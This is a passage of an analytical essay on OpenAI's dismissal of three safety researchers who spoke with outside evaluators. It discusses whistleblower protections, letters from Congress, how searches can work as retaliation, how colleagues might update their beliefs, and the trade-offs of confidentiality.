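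Koch and his co-writers accuse OpenAI of hypocrisy. On 12 September Sam Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The dismissals do not prove that these promises were insincere, because a company can intend to share information through an agreed procedure and still discipline someone who goes around it. But an employee who had just heard the chief executive endorse that kind of access could easily have misjudged how much she was free to say, and OpenAI would bear much of the blame for her mistake.

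The law may give someone in Korbak's position little help, because SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators such as METR. It might protect his internal work better than it protects his conversations with the evaluator his employer had asked him to help.

### The letters to OpenAI

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor, and to reaffirm publicly that staff could raise concerns inside and outside the company. They also asked it to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations, and to share their letter widely among staff. They did not ask for their jobs back. The letter covered their own conduct and OpenAI's culture but did not describe any model's design, so publishing it put few secrets at risk.

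On 29 October, 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman. Constantin reports that they asked 11 sets of questions and wanted answers by 13 November. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why sharing it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep the company's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

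These are good questions, but a letter from individual members of Congress does not compel an answer the way a subpoena would. The lawmakers also described the three researchers as "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI had dismissed for sharing information with a safety group. The researchers don't concede that much. They say they did their jobs and shared nothing confidential. It would be fairer to call them safety advocates whom OpenAI accused of mishandling information.

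The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI's 31 August reply to their earlier letter had left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring. If so, Congress had to learn from a newspaper that staff had predicted part of the problem.

### How an internal report exposes its author

When an employee reports a concern internally, the company learns who is worried and what she knows. Even an anonymous report may identify her if few colleagues had access to the same records. She can also reveal her views without filing a report, for example by arguing in meetings for months that models should stay easy to monitor.

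Once a company knows which employee raised a concern, it can review what she has done through her work email, her documents and the records of every file she has opened. It may also ask for her personal phone, as OpenAI reportedly did. She can refuse, but that may look like guilt, and in much of the United States an employer can dismiss someone for almost any reason the law does not specifically forbid.

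A lab can punish employees for raising concerns even if every dismissal rests on a genuine breach of its information rules, because it can search those employees more often than others. A thorough search will often find something, since the rules are broad and people are careless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search would reveal a breach by 30 percent of a lab's staff. Each year the lab searches 1 percent of ordinary employees and 20 percent of those who have raised a serious concern, and it dismisses everyone it catches. An ordinary employee then has a 0.3 percent chance of dismissal, while one who raised a concern has a 6 percent chance, 20 times as high.

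A breach can be real and still be a pretext for dismissal. When a company cites a breach, it may have invented it, found a real one for which it would have fired anyone, or found a real one that it would have overlooked in an employee who caused no trouble. Distinguishing the last two cases requires finding out what happened to other people who did the same thing.

Investigators can also have an honest reason to search the critics first. The article about Astra concerned models that are hard to monitor, and Korbak had worked on why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. His expertise gave him access to the information and a plausible interest in the subject, which made him a natural suspect for a leak, so even an investigator with no grudge would have wanted to talk to him early. It also made him an obvious target for anyone who wanted the campaign to stop.

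An employee can reduce the risk without keeping quiet. Ruth should report only what she learned through access she was supposed to have, and she should not take any files. If her job involves talking to outsiders, she should get written permission stating what she may discuss and on which app. Balesni says he checked with his managers throughout, and he still lost his job. Written approval would at least make it harder for the company to say that an employee had acted alone. Ruth should also avoid disappearing messages for work, because she could not use them later to show that she kept the company's secrets.

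### Why outsiders can seldom tell

Both sides in these disputes have reasons to withhold the evidence that would settle them. To prove that an employee leaked a model's design, a company might have to describe the design. An employee who wants to show that the document she shared was harmless usually cannot publish it, because her confidentiality agreement still binds her. Lawyers on each side will advise saying little in case there is a lawsuit. OpenAI's failure to publish details is therefore only weak evidence that it has none, and the researchers' failure to publish their chats with Greenblatt is only weak evidence that they leaked.

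Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, takes the firings as a sign that AI labs alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents, which is slightly too strong for incidents that affect other people. Koch and his co-writers note that OpenAI disclosed the July breach only after Hugging Face had announced it, and that outside investigators discovered at least one other incident that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks. But a dismissal has no outside victim with its own records, so the public has to rely on the company, the former employee and leaks.

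In a confidential review, a member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could read the investigation file, ask METR what Korbak had told it, and compare his treatment with that of other staff who had dealt with METR. The committee could then tell employees whether the company had applied its rules evenly, without revealing what anyone had shared.

### What colleagues may conclude

Colleagues of a dismissed employee have more evidence than the public does. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that her lab punishes people for raising concerns. She estimates that in a given year, such a lab has a 50 percent chance of dismissing a prominent safety advocate and being accused of retaliation. She puts the chance at 20 percent for a fair lab, because fair labs also dismiss people who then dispute the reason. If such a dismissal happens, she should raise her estimate of the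 chance that her lab punishes people to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.16), or about 38 percent. This is a considerable increase, but she should still think the lab is more likely to be fair.

Then she remembers that half her team talked to outside researchers in the same way, with their managers' knowledge, and kept their jobs. If this pattern is four times as likely at a lab that punishes critics as at a fair one, her estimate rises to about 71 percent. Her knowledge of normal practice should change her estimate more than the dismissal itself. Korbak and colleagues appealed to such knowledge when they wrote that OpenAI might now be dismissing people for conduct it had considered normal a month earlier. Their former colleagues can judge whether that is true, though outsiders mostly cannot.

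She should be careful not to count the same evidence several times. Three dismissals on one day, after one investigation, are closer to one event than to three. Aschenbrenner's case adds evidence because it happened more than two years earlier and followed a similar pattern. He was a safety researcher who took up a cause inside OpenAI, and the company later dismissed him over information he had shared outside. But people tend to remember the advocates who lost their jobs and forget those who didn't. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed a petition for slower AI development, which popularized the term "pacing" that Wang had introduced. If OpenAI has dismissed few of them, that is evidence that it tolerates public disagreement on at least some questions.

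Believing that the lab retaliates is also different from believing that its channels don't work, because a company may fix a problem and still punish the person who pointed it out. For an employee who thinks nobody would listen, the executives' answer to the two warnings about monitoring is better evidence than any of the dismissals, because they were responding to a safety concern. But OpenAI has paused work on its most capable models and built new monitors since the breach, so executives might take the same warning more seriously today.

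A dismissal also doesn't discredit every channel equally. Korbak says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. A colleague might reasonably hesitate to take a similar concern to that executive, even though the executive may not have made the decision. She has learned much less about the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a launch and has members Altman cannot dismiss. She could watch how it handles the three researchers' letter, since a serious inquiry would be a good reason to trust it.

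If OpenAI dismissed the three for talking to outsiders, as Korbak and Balesni say it told them, a cautious colleague would learn that outside contact is dangerous. That gives her no reason to skip the internal channel and go to a journalist, which would expose her more. She would have a reason only if she believed the company had really dismissed them for what they argued inside. The public evidence does not establish that, although someone who had been in the meetings might know enough to believe it reasonably.

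### Confidentiality and the chilling effect

Korbak and colleagues argue that the dismissals have made people at OpenAI afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They had been gone for only a week when they wrote this, and they had an interest in showing that the company had acted badly. Wang also warned remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups, which may have frightened some of them. But the claim that staff are afraid is plausible, and the three are better placed than most to hear from worried former colleagues.

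The company also has a real need for secrecy. Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals came weeks after an OpenAI engineer was arrested for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. Safety advocates often want more secrecy too. Aschenbrenner complained in his memo that OpenAI guarded its secrets too loosely, and Korbak and colleagues thought that the Astra leak had damaged their work. Leaks can also weaken internal reporting, since executives who fear them will show plans and test results to fewer people, and safety staff can't raise concerns about plans and results they haven't seen.

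So OpenAI is entitled to punish leaks, even by people with good motives, but it does not need to leave staff guessing about what counts as a leak. Employees who do not know will avoid anything that might be one, even if all three dismissals were fully justified. Some of the chilling effect therefore comes from OpenAI's silence about its rules rather than from the dismissals. OpenAI could reduce that part, with almost no risk to its secrets, by telling staff who may approve contact with an evaluator, which apps they may use and whether a manager's approval protects them if the company later objects.

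Searches of personal phones are harder to justify. An employee's phone may hold messages to her lawyer, or to a regulator she is legally entitled to contact without telling her employer. If she expects the security team to read these messages, she may never send them, so searches can discourage the reports that legislators most wanted to protect. A lab with strong evidence of a leak could ask an outside lawyer to search the phone only for the leaked material and pass on nothing else. This would take longer than a search by the security team, but the lab could still find the leak without learning who had contacted the attorney general.
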